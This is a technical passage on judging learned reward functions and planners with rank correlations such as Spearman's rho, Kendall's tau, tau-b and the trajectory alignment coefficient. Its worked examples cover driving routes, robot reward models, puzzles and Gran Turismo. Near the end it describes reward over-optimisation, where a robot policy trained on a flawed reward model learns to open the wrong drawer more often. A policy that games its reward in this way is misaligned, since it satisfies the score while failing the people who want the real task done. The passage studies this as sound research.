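The most complete rankings come from simulators, where the researcher wrote the reward and can score any plan. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) run each candidate plan in a simulator and measure how far from the goal it ends. Such a ranking shows whether a planner's cost agrees with simulated outcomes, but not whether it agrees with a demonstrator, because no demonstrator is involved.

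A single demonstration provides one ordering, the order of its frames. In a video of a successful task, later frames are usually closer to completion, so a reward model should value them more highly. *Value-order correlation* is the rank correlation between the model's values and the order of the frames. A model whose values simply increased with time would score a perfect 1 and miss every mistake. Tian and colleagues show something close to this in a video of a robot that lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it was told to avoid. All three reward models they tested assign rising values throughout the collision.

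*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) treats a high value-order correlation on successful videos as evidence only about ordering in time. Testing whether a model recognises setbacks requires videos that contain them. *ViVa* (2026) similarly notes that, for two models trained on tasks such as folding shirts, a higher correlation did not necessarily mean better values. It also measures how many hand-marked milestones and errors each model detects.

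### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose the evaluator has the driver's complete ranking, with rank 1 for the lowest cost.

| Route | True rank | Rank under objective 1 | Rank under objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Spearman's rho* uses the difference $d_i$ between each item's two ranks. For $n$ items without ties,

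$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Learned objective 1 swaps routes A and B, so each is off by one place. The squared differences sum to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Learned objective 2 puts B two places too low and C and D one place too high. The squared differences sum to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$.

*Kendall's tau* looks at pairs. A pair is *concordant* if both rankings place it the same way round and *discordant* if they disagree. With $P$ concordant and $Q$ discordant pairs,

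$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five routes make ten pairs. Objective 1 reverses only A and B, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. Objective 2 wrongly ranks both C and D ahead of B, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

Tau is the easier of the two to interpret. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, which is 90% for objective 1 and 80% for objective 2. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards from images, uses this conversion to explain its results, noting that a tau of 0.5 means three quarters of the pairs are in the right order.

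Rho is usually further from zero than tau on the same data, as it is for both objectives here. Wang and colleagues report both coefficients for one of their models, with an average rho of 0.34 and an average tau of 0.24. Comparing one study's rho with another's tau would therefore favour the study that used rho.

Objective 1 scores higher on both coefficients, but it leads a planner to choose B, whose true cost is 2 higher than A's. Objective 2 leads the planner to choose A, as the driver did. A planner uses only the top of the ranking, which depends on the four pairs that include A, while the coefficients also count the other six pairs.

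### Using only the observed choice

For a real driver, the evaluator may know only that A came first. The evaluator can then give A rank 1 and treat the other four as tied. That leaves six of the ten pairs tied, so they are neither concordant nor discordant.

*Tau-b* is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties. The formula that SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses is

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

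where $T$ counts pairs tied only in the first ranking and $U$ counts pairs tied only in the second. StatsDirect's *Kendall's Tau Distribution* gives an equivalent formula that subtracts the tied pairs from the total for each ranking.

The driver's ranking has six tied pairs, so $T = 6$. Neither learned objective has ties, so $U = 0$. Objective 1 ranks A ahead of C, D and E but behind B, so $P = 3$ and $Q = 1$. Objective 2 ranks A ahead of all four, so $P = 4$ and $Q = 0$.

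$$\tau_b(\text{objective 1}) = \frac{3-1}{\sqrt{10 \times 4}} = 0.32 \qquad \tau_b(\text{objective 2}) = \frac{4-0}{\sqrt{10 \times 4}} = 0.63$$

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rho, full true order | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tau, full true order | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tau-b, only A's first place known | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Route chosen | B | A |
| True loss | 2 | 0 |

The result reverses even though the driver, routes and objectives are the same. With the full order, objective 1 gets credit for ranking B ahead of C and D, but the observed choice contains no information about those pairs.

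Objective 2 ranks the driver's route first but scores only 0.63. The formula treats the four rejected routes as equally good, so it penalises any objective that ranks them differently. The penalty grows with the number of alternatives. For one chosen route among $n$, the highest possible tau-b for an objective without ties is $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.63 for five routes and 0.2 for fifty. A score of 0.2 could therefore mean perfect agreement or almost none, depending on how many routes the evaluator listed.

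The underlying mistake is treating unknown preferences as ties. The driver probably prefers B to E, but the evaluator hasn't observed that preference. Leaving out such pairs gives $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, called Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which is 0.5 for objective 1 and 1 for objective 2. With a single observed choice, all of these scores depend only on the chosen route's position in the learned ranking, so the evaluator might as well report that position, which is second of five for objective 1 and first of five for objective 2.

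Ties also affect Spearman's rho. Tied items are usually given their average rank, which is 3.5 for B, C, D and E. The shortcut formula, which uses squared rank differences, is then wrong, and the evaluator has to calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. For objective 2, the shortcut gives 0.75, but the correct value is 0.71. For objective 1, the correct value is 0.35.

Graded demonstrations also produce many ties, because several trajectories can have the same grade. The robot benchmark in *RynnValue* (2026) has 976 trajectories labelled as failed, suboptimal or successful, and uses *tau-a*, the original formula, which doesn't adjust for ties. If a task had two trajectories with each label, 3 of its 15 pairs would be ties, and a model that ordered the other 12 correctly would score 0.8. Readers therefore need evaluators to say which version of tau they used.

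### How much five routes can show

Five routes can be arranged in only 120 ways, so even a tau of 0.8 can arise by chance. One arrangement matches the true order exactly and four differ from it by a single discordant pair, so a random ordering would do at least as well as objective 1 about 4% of the time (5 of 120). Objective 2 has only one more discordant pair, which lowers its tau to 0.6, and a random ordering would do at least as well about 12% of the time (14 of 120).

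More items help. If two rankings are unrelated and have no ties, tau averages zero and has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau) = \frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}$$

For unrelated rankings, tau has a standard deviation of 0.41 with five items, 0.15 with 24 and 0.09 with 64. A tau of 0.3 with 24 items is therefore about two standard deviations above chance.

Chance is a very weak baseline, however, because nobody would propose an objective that orders routes at random. A fairer comparison is with other objectives that penalise both minutes and turns but differ in the relative weight they give each.

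| Exchange rate (minutes per turn) | Order of routes | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1/3 | B, A, C, D, E | 0.8 |
| 1/3 to 3 | A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 |
| 3 to 5 | A, C, B, D, E | 0.8 |
| Over 5 | A, C, D, B, E | 0.6 |

No such objective can score below 0.6, apart from possible ties at the boundaries. In seven of the ten pairs, one route is slower and has at least as many turns, so the exchange rate doesn't affect their order. The rate affects only the pairs of B with A, C and D. Objective 2, at ten minutes per turn, has the lowest possible score, although 0.6 would look respectable in a results table.

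A wide range of rates can produce a perfect score. An objective that trades a turn for 2.9 minutes gets a tau of 1, although the driver would trade it for one minute. The driver's two choices, before and after the roadworks, had already narrowed the rate to the same range, so a complete ranking of these five routes would add no information about it.

This qualifies a theoretical argument for rankings from Brown, Goo and Niekum, who proved that a complete ranking of policies leaves no more uncertainty about a linear reward than knowing the best policy does, and often leaves less. They also calculated that if each comparison cut the space of possible weights at random, seven would be enough to remove 99% of it, but they acknowledge that nobody can sample comparisons that way in practice. Among the five routes, seven comparisons could remove nothing if the evaluator already knew that the driver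 dislikes minutes and turns.

### What the ranks leave out

Ranks discard the size of differences. If route E took three hours, no rank in the example would change, and tau would still be 0.8. If B cost 12.01 instead of 14, objective 1's mistake would hardly matter, and if B cost 15.9, it would be almost twice as serious as it is now, but tau would be 0.8 either way.

Kendall's tau also weights a mistake at the top of the ranking the same as one further down. Consider a third objective that minimises minutes plus four times the turns. It orders the routes A, C, B, D, E, which swaps second and third place. With one discordant pair, it has the same tau of 0.8 and rho of 0.9 as objective 1. A planner using this third objective picks A on ordinary days and loses nothing. If roadworks close A, it picks C instead of B and loses 2. A planner using objective 1 loses 2 on every ordinary day and nothing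 during the roadworks.

Rho penalises an item more the further it is out of place, which is why misplacing B lowers objective 2's score by 0.3. But it measures that distance in ranks, not in minutes or true cost, and gives no extra weight to errors at the top of the list.

Pearson's correlation compares the numbers themselves and therefore accounts for the size of differences. On the five routes, it is 0.94 for objective 1 and 0.86 for objective 2, so it is still higher for the objective that picks the wrong route. Like the rank correlations, it uses every candidate, so good agreement about bad routes can outweigh an error about the best one.

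Reporting both Spearman and Pearson correlations can still be informative. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) reports both for simulated tasks with several agents, where the true rewards were known. In one task, three agents cooperated to reach three landmarks. The rewards from an older imitation method had an average Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the true rewards, but a Pearson correlation of only 0.56. The older method therefore recovered the order of the rewards much better than their relative sizes.

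In another task, one agent tried to reach a landmark while an adversary tried to keep it away. The new method from Yu and colleagues had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 and an average Pearson correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.54 and 0.45 for the older method. The new method's Spearman correlation was much higher for the adversary's reward (0.91) than for the other agent's (0.53).

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later used the same check on rewards learned from video. It simulated a person who wanted a robot arm to push objects together instead of one at a time, and compared the learned and true rewards over 100 videos for each of three versions of the task. The paper's method had average Spearman correlations of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.61, while learning a reward directly from the same number of simulated preferences gave 0.38, 0.31 and 0.26. The simulated person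 ranked videos using the true reward, so these figures measure how well each method recovers a known objective, not how well it would work with real people, who are less consistent.

### Different candidates, different scores

Averages like these depend heavily on which items the evaluator includes. The route example can produce almost any result.

| Candidate set | Tau, objective 1 | Tau, objective 2 |
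|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All five routes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All five and five long detours | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last row assumes that both objectives rank the detours last and in the right order. Adding the detours makes both objectives look excellent, although a planner would never use one and would make the same choices as before.

Newer evaluations of robot reward models show the same effect by splitting the candidate set. In *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer ranked 10 to 15 robot runs for each of three tasks, consistently placing successful runs above failed ones. *RoboGrade* then calculates Spearman's rho between this ranking and several scores, first over all runs and then separately for successes and failures.

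| Score | All runs | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B, a learned reward model | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| RoboReward-8B, a learned reward model | 0.41 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Number of retries | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Robometer-4B scores well over all runs, mainly because it separates successes from failures. Among successful runs, it does no better than RoboReward-8B. The number of retries is almost useless as a metric over all runs but is the best of the three among successes. The exact values are unreliable because splitting 10 to 15 runs into two groups leaves few in each. Still, the fall from 0.73 to 0.22 is a good reason not to use the overall figure as evidence that a model can rank two successful runs.

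The difficulty of the comparisons similarly affects tau. Tian and colleagues found that reward models ordered 72–77% of pairs as humans did on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% on tool-use tasks. Without ties, those percentages correspond to taus of about 0.44–0.54 and 0.04–0.24. *Rewarding DINO* reports very different taus for expert and random trajectories, and attributes this to the much smaller differences in reward within the random ones.

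### Rank agreement during a search

A planner creates a special version of this problem because its search changes the candidate set. The search starts with plans of every quality and gradually discards those the planner scores poorly. Wang and colleagues measured rank agreement over the course of such a search.

They studied planners that use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. The network turns a camera image into a list of numbers, predicts how the list will change under a plan, and measures the distance between the predicted end point and the list for an image of the goal. That distance is the planner's cost. The search proceeds as follows:

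1. Draw 300 random plans.
2. Calculate the cost of each with the world model.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest, called the *elite* plans.
4. Draw new plans similar to those 30, and repeat for 30 rounds.

For the basic test, the researchers took 30 pairs of starting points and goals and drew 64 random plans for each. They ran every plan in the simulator to find its real cost, the distance between the final state and the goal. They calculated Spearman's rho between the model's costs and the real costs and averaged it over the 30 pairs. In a second test, they used 15 pairs and measured rho in the first round, halfway through the search, and among the final 30 elite plans.

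These were the results on a task where the robot has to push a block to a target position:

| World model | Random plans | Halfway | Elite plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| With extra training to predict actions | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

The extra training clearly improved the ranking of random plans. Halfway through the search, the two models performed almost the same, and among the elite plans neither model's ranking agreed usefully with the simulator's. A paper that reported only the first column would show a real improvement, but not in choosing among the plans the robot might carry out.

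The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose that the model's distances are always between $\mu$ and $L$ times the real ones, apart from a prediction error of at most $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues proved that the model is certain to rank plan $i$ ahead of plan $j$ if their real costs satisfy

$$\mu\, c_j > L\, c_i + 2\epsilon$$

With $\mu = 1$, $L = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, for example, a plan with a real cost of 4 is guaranteed to rank ahead of another plan only if the other's real cost is above 8. Random plans often differ by that much, but elite plans are usually much closer together. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model can still order close plans correctly.

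A near-zero correlation among elite plans is less of a concern if all of them are good. The model with extra training reached the goal in 92.7% of attempts, compared with 49.3% for the original, even though its agreement at the final stage was no better. To judge whether the final errors matter, an evaluator would need to know how much the real costs of the elite plans differ, which rho does not measure.

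The decline was smaller on a task where a jointed arm has to reach a position: the original model's rho was 0.47 for random plans, 0.45 halfway and 0.22 for elite plans. On a third task, moving a cube, rho was not a useful measure. Most random plans never touched the cube, so it ended in the same place, and in some sets 63 of the 64 plans had the same real cost. If all 64 are tied, rho is undefined, and if only one differs, rho depends entirely on where the model ranks that plan. Wang and colleagues sensibly reported no correlation for this task.

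The study covers a few short simulated tasks and one search method, mostly with one training run per model, so the size of the decline may differ elsewhere. Agreement is worth measuring on the plans the search reaches, as well as on random ones, wherever a simulator makes this possible.

### Comparing people and a planner on 24 puzzles

When the ranked items are problems, a rank correlation can compare a planner with people directly, without a reward function. Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Plan, Yet Human* with the Tower of London, a test clinicians use to assess planning. Participants rearrange three coloured beads on three pegs to match a target in as few moves as possible.

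The planner was AICON, a control method designed for robot manipulation. At each step, it calculates which available change would reduce the distance to the goal most steeply, including indirect changes such as removing a bead that blocks another. It doesn't search through future moves. According to an earlier paper, AICON performs poorly when subgoals conflict, much as people with Parkinson's disease do. Migacev and colleagues wanted to know whether the same puzzles are hard for it.

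They used existing results on 24 puzzles from 155 healthy people, 51 with Parkinson's disease, 29 with mild cognitive impairment and 60 who had had a stroke. For each group, they ranked the puzzles twice, by the share of participants who solved them and by the average number of unnecessary moves among those who did. They then ranked the puzzles by the number of unnecessary moves AICON made and compared this ranking with those of each group using Kendall's tau.

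The simplest of the three baselines ranked puzzles by the minimum number of moves needed to solve them. The other two measured difficulty by the number of positions visited in a breadth-first search, which explores all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so on. One searched from one end of the puzzle, and the other searched from both ends until the searches met.

AICON has two adjustable parameters, so the researchers chose the values that gave the highest tau on 22 puzzles and tested them on the remaining two. They repeated this for 120 pairs of held-out puzzles, chosen at random from the 276 possible pairs.

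AICON's average tau on the held-out puzzles was positive for every group and close to its tau on the puzzles used for fitting. For healthy people, the two-ended search did at least as well as AICON. For the three patient groups, AICON did better, most clearly for unnecessary moves by people with Parkinson's disease. Its advantage over the baselines was statistically significant for the Parkinson's and stroke groups, but not for the group with mild cognitive impairment. The minimum number of moves was the weakest predictor throughout.

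Two held-out puzzles make only one pair, so each test gives a tau of 1, 0 or −1. A single result is almost uninformative, but the average is meaningful. If AICON ordered 90 pairs correctly and 30 incorrectly, its average would be 0.5. For a baseline with nothing to fit, the average over all 276 pairs would be exactly its tau-a on the 24 puzzles. The 120 tests are not independent. Each puzzle appears in ten of them on average, so one puzzle that AICON badly misjudges can lower several results.

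The rank correlation also depends on the candidate set. When one held-out puzzle was easy and the other hard, every method ordered them almost perfectly. The methods differed when the two puzzles were similarly difficult. When both were easy, AICON's tau stayed positive, while breadth-first search did much worse for the patient groups. All methods did worse when both were hard. With fewer pairs in each category, none of these comparisons was statistically significant.

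Migacev and colleagues conclude that people whose planning is impaired rely more on reacting to what is in front of them. The reversal between healthy people and patients supports this, especially since the earlier paper had suggested the link to Parkinson's disease before anyone ran the comparison. But breadth-first search is a poor model of human planning. The paper cites work in which it explained healthy people's behaviour badly, while planners that adjust how far they look ahead explained it best. AICON therefore matches the patients better than a weak planner does, but a planner with a limited, adjustable horizon might match them as well as AICON.

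The ranking also compares only how hard the puzzles are. AICON and a patient could each need two extra moves on the same puzzle but move different beads at every step.

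## Checking a learned objective against human preferences

Nobody knows a real driver's true reward function, but an evaluator can ask people which of two trips they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses such answers to compute the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Unlike distances between reward functions, such as EPIC and STARC, the coefficient can be computed from the person's answers without the true reward.

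### Calculating the coefficient

1. Show a person pairs of trajectories and record which one they prefer in each pair, or that they have no preference.
2. Calculate the *return* of each trajectory under the candidate reward function, meaning its total reward, discounted if the system discounts.
3. For each pair the person judged, note which trajectory has the higher return.
4. Count the agreements, the disagreements and the pairs that only one side treats as a tie.
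5. Put these counts into the tau-b formula.

The items can also be gambles between trajectories, and the reward function scores each gamble by its expected return. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward function assigns 10 to a safe drive, 0 to leaving the car parked and −50 to a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$.

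| Option | Return | Rank by return | Rank a person would probably give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90/10 gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Without the gamble, it would be 1, because the reward function puts the three certain outcomes in the right order. However, its crash penalty is too small. With a penalty of 50, driving beats staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. The penalty would have to exceed 90 to make a 10% risk unacceptable, and 990 for a 1% risk. Including gambles in the ranking therefore recovers some of the information about size that is lost when only certain outcomes are ranked.

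An evaluator doesn't have to ask the person about every pair. For the five routes to work, the evaluator could ask only about the three pairs whose order depends on the exchange rate between minutes and turns (B with A, C and D). Learned objective 1 gets two of these right and scores 0.33, while learned objective 2 gets one right and scores −0.33. Both looked better on all ten pairs, where they scored 0.8 and 0.6.

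Step 3 assumes that people compare trajectories by total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) questions this assumption, because it implies that people would favour a poor decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. The paper proposes that people judge how good the decisions were. Suppose two drivers arrive safely, but one speeds through a red light and the other drives carefully. Both trips have a total reward of 10 in the example above, but most people would prefer the careful one. The coefficient would then fall even if the values for a safe drive and a crash were right.

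### Changes to the reward that don't affect the score

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the returns, so the coefficient stays the same. With potential shaping, the added terms cancel in an endless task, except for the potential $\Phi$ of the starting state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[ r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \; - \; \Phi(s_0)$$

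If both trajectories in a pair start in the same state, or in states drawn from the same distribution, both lose the same expected amount and their order stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that if the starting distributions differ, some choice of $\Phi$ will reverse the order.

For example, suppose a trip from home costs 12 and a trip from a friend's house to the same office costs 15. Setting $\Phi$ to −5 at the friend's house and 0 everywhere else adds 5 to the return of the second trip (ignoring discounting). Its cost falls to 10, so it now ranks above the trip from home. The coefficient would change even though the best route from each house stays the same.

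These proofs assume tasks that never end, but recordings are finite. After $T$ steps, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, which depends on where the trajectory ended. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 200 steps, it is still 13% of the final state's potential. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length. A bonus of 2 per minute would raise route A's return from −12 to 8 and route E's from −22 to 10, so the worst route would score higher than the best.

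### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward function. They recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and used a small grid world with food and water in its corners. The simulated agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it aims to go without hunger for as many steps as possible. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. Each participant worked under three conditions.

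| Information about the two reward functions | Choices that led to better-performing agents |
|---|---|
| Weights only | 65% |
| Weights and coefficient | 93% |
| Weights, coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% |

The improvement was statistically significant, and participants also reported a lower mental workload with the coefficient. But the "expert" was the task's performance measure, which also determined which choice was correct. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the coefficient works when human judgements are inconsistent.

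Most of the choices were also fairly easy, because in 11 of the 12 pairs one of the reward functions was nearly useless. Agents trained on it went without hunger for an average of only one or two steps out of 200, compared with 30 to 52 for the other. The coefficient clearly helped people spot a broken reward function, but only one pair, with averages of 39 and 31, tested whether it helped them choose between two that worked.

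### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave eleven practitioners a harder task. They had to tune the reward function for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The function has eight weights, for features such as distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the authors had chosen the better clip in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, they could see the new returns of both clips. Six of the eleven participants also saw the coefficient.

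The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and measured how often they landed on the pad.

| Group | Final coefficient | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| With the coefficient | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
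| | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The average landing rate was 0.63 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it (one-sided p = 0.042). This evidence is fragile because a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, and if one more person in the group without the coefficient had produced a perfect lander, the one-sided value would have been about 0.20. The study supports the claim that the coefficient can help experienced people with this task, but it can't show how large the benefit is.

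Participants who had the coefficient still made many adjustments, averaging 44 compared with 50 for those without it, but they rated the work as less demanding.

The individual results also give reason not to read too much into a score. Every reward function that scored 0.61 or less failed completely. Above that, landing rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and a reward function that scored 0.62 produced a better lander than one that scored 0.75. Across all 11 participants, the tau-b between coefficient and landing rate is about 0.51.

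### How many comparisons are enough

Ranking trajectories takes time, so it is useful to know how few are enough. In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on random sets of 12 trajectories and again on 1,200. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83, which rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. This is encouraging, but even a full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 pairwise comparisons.

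A test in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 was less encouraging. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten reward functions at a time. They used the coefficient to select five for training, to avoid training all ten. A second model then compared the five resulting drivers' behaviour in pairs, and its preferences became data for the next round. Ten runs of four rounds produced 400 preferences.

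Ma and colleagues used these preferences to test whether the reward function with the higher coefficient produces the preferred driver. They drew samples of different sizes and calculated each reward function's coefficient on each sample. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only when the sample contained about 100 preferences or more. No run had collected more than 40, so they concluded that their filter had probably contributed little.

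The preferences came from a model rather than from people, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the model agreed with human judges almost as often (74% of the time) as the judges agreed with one another (79%). If anything, the test was too easy, since the preferences to be predicted included those in the sample.

In a different Gran Turismo experiment, Muslimani and colleagues found that the average coefficient was about the same with 25 preferences as with 100, and described it as robust to small datasets. However, an average over many random samples should barely depend on their size. An evaluator has only one sample and needs to know how far off its coefficient could be. Suppose a reward function matches 80% of a person's preferences, giving a coefficient of 0.6 if there are no ties. With independent comparisons, the standard error is 0.25 for 10 comparisons, 0.16 for 25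 and 0.08 for 100. A small sample can be enough to detect a reward function that is badly wrong, but not to reliably distinguish a coefficient of 0.6 from 0.7.

### Training on the coefficient

Since manual tuning was so laborious, Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward functions to maximise the coefficient directly. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for this because it changes in jumps, when a pair switches from disagreement to agreement, and is flat in between. Their differentiable version, *Soft-TAC*, replaces the count with a smooth curve:

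$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } \; y \cdot \tanh\!\left(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\right)$$

Here $G$ is the return, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 if they preferred $\tau_2$. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and levels off at both ends. As $\alpha$ grows, each pair's contribution approaches 1 or −1, so the average approaches the original coefficient if the data has no ties. The training loss is 1 minus this average.

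Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning from preferences, mainly in that it levels off. A pair that the model gets badly wrong has a large effect on the weight updates under cross-entropy but almost none under Soft-TAC, which helps when the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, if some reward function fits all the true preferences, wrong labels don't change which reward functions are best, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. However, the proof applies in the limit of large $\alpha$, and their experiments used $\alpha = 1$.

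The same property can prevent a real error from being corrected. In the driving example, the reward function wrongly ranks the gamble above the parked car by a margin of 4. With $\alpha = 1$, the slope of the Soft-TAC loss at that margin is about 0.001, compared with 0.98 for cross-entropy. Training with Soft-TAC would therefore discount this pair, the only informative comparison, much like a labelling mistake and leave the crash penalty almost unchanged.

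These were the results after training agents on the learned reward functions:

| Task | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's standard reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (a robot arm), final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo, fastest lap | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

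Soft-TAC had the better average on all four tasks, but only the lap-time difference between the two losses was statistically significant. On the first three tasks, both methods were well short of the standard reward.

A high coefficient is no longer independent evidence once training has maximised it, just as a small feature-count gap on the training data shows only that the fitting worked. The ten Lunar Lander reward functions learned with Soft-TAC scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on the 148 comparisons. The standard reward scored 0.62, yet its agents landed on the pad every time. The person who labelled the clips also preferred fast landings to slow ones and, among failures, quick crashes to long hovering that wasted fuel. A reward function can therefore earn a high coefficient without overfitting, by ranking such pairs correctly, and still produce agents that are worse at landing.

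In Gran Turismo, the coefficient barely distinguished the trained reward functions. The two behind the lap times above scored 0.97 and 0.965, although one produced laps seven seconds faster. In another experiment, which aimed to produce a timid driver, the Soft-TAC reward functions scored about −0.27, so they contradicted most of the preferences used to train them. The resulting drivers were still much more timid than the standard one, averaging 1.0 collisions per race instead of 4.4. However, training could change only two of the weights, and the researchers picked the most timid versions of each driver for evaluation, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the learned weights alone.

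Training an agent on the finished reward function is a second round of optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual pattern of over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about eventually falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains this by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The two may be correlated in the preference data, so the reward predicts preferences well there. Optimisation then favours outputs with a high spurious part, whether or not they are good. A coefficient calculated before the agent starts training can't detect this, because the data doesn't yet include the trajectories the agent will discover.

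### The whole ranking or only the top

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, argue for scoring a learned reward by how it ranks trajectories rather than by how well an agent trained on it performs. They learned reward functions for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, where training any agent is resource-intensive and finding the best policy is intractable. Poor performance could therefore come from poor training as easily as from a poor reward. They also point out that an agent's performance depends only on the highest-ranked trajectories, while the coefficient tests the order of all of them.

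Muslimani and colleagues add that a system that learns while in use tries many mediocre policies before it finds a good one. Two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the mediocre ones differently, which matters if the system's mistakes while learning are harmful.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their argument holds only if the evaluation set is large and diverse. They used 500 trajectories with a common starting state and compared each learned reward with a known true one. On one version of the insulin task, their method scored 0.74, while asking a language model to write the reward function directly scored between 0.16 and 0.27. However, the trajectories came from agents training on the true reward, which gives them no incentive to explore loopholes that exist only in the learned reward, so even 500 trajectories may contain none of these loopholes.

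The choice of trajectories matters just as much when researchers use the coefficient to compare methods. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used trajectories from training, and its own method had the highest coefficient on two of three simulated tasks. If each method was scored on trajectories from its own training run, part of the difference in scores may come from the trajectories.

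The main objection is that a planner acts only on the top of the ranking. Learned objective 1 ranks the wrong route first despite its higher coefficient, and asking only about the three informative pairs doesn't change that. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a similar point about language models, proving that errors among the highest-reward outputs have by far the largest effect on the result of training. If the reward is inaccurate there, performance can look acceptable while the model stays close to its starting point, then collapse as training moves it further away.

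The most direct evidence comes from *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested the reward model Robometer on a robot that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer scored a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 85% of the time. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

The overall figure did not show this because wrong-drawer runs made up only about 17% of all failures. In most of the other failures the robot achieved very little, so Robometer easily ranked them below the successes. Even if it had ranked every wrong-drawer run above every success, the overall figure would still have been about 76%.

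Luo and colleagues then trained the robot's policy on Robometer's scores. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which was within the margin of error. The policies behaved similarly on a physical robot.

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all runs 0.32. When training keeps the policy close to its starting point, any behaviour that scores above the average of the behaviours it can replace becomes more common. Wrong-drawer runs therefore became more common even though successes scored higher. The harder a system optimises, the more the outcome depends on the top of the ranking alone. The extreme case is a route planner that always takes the route it scores best.

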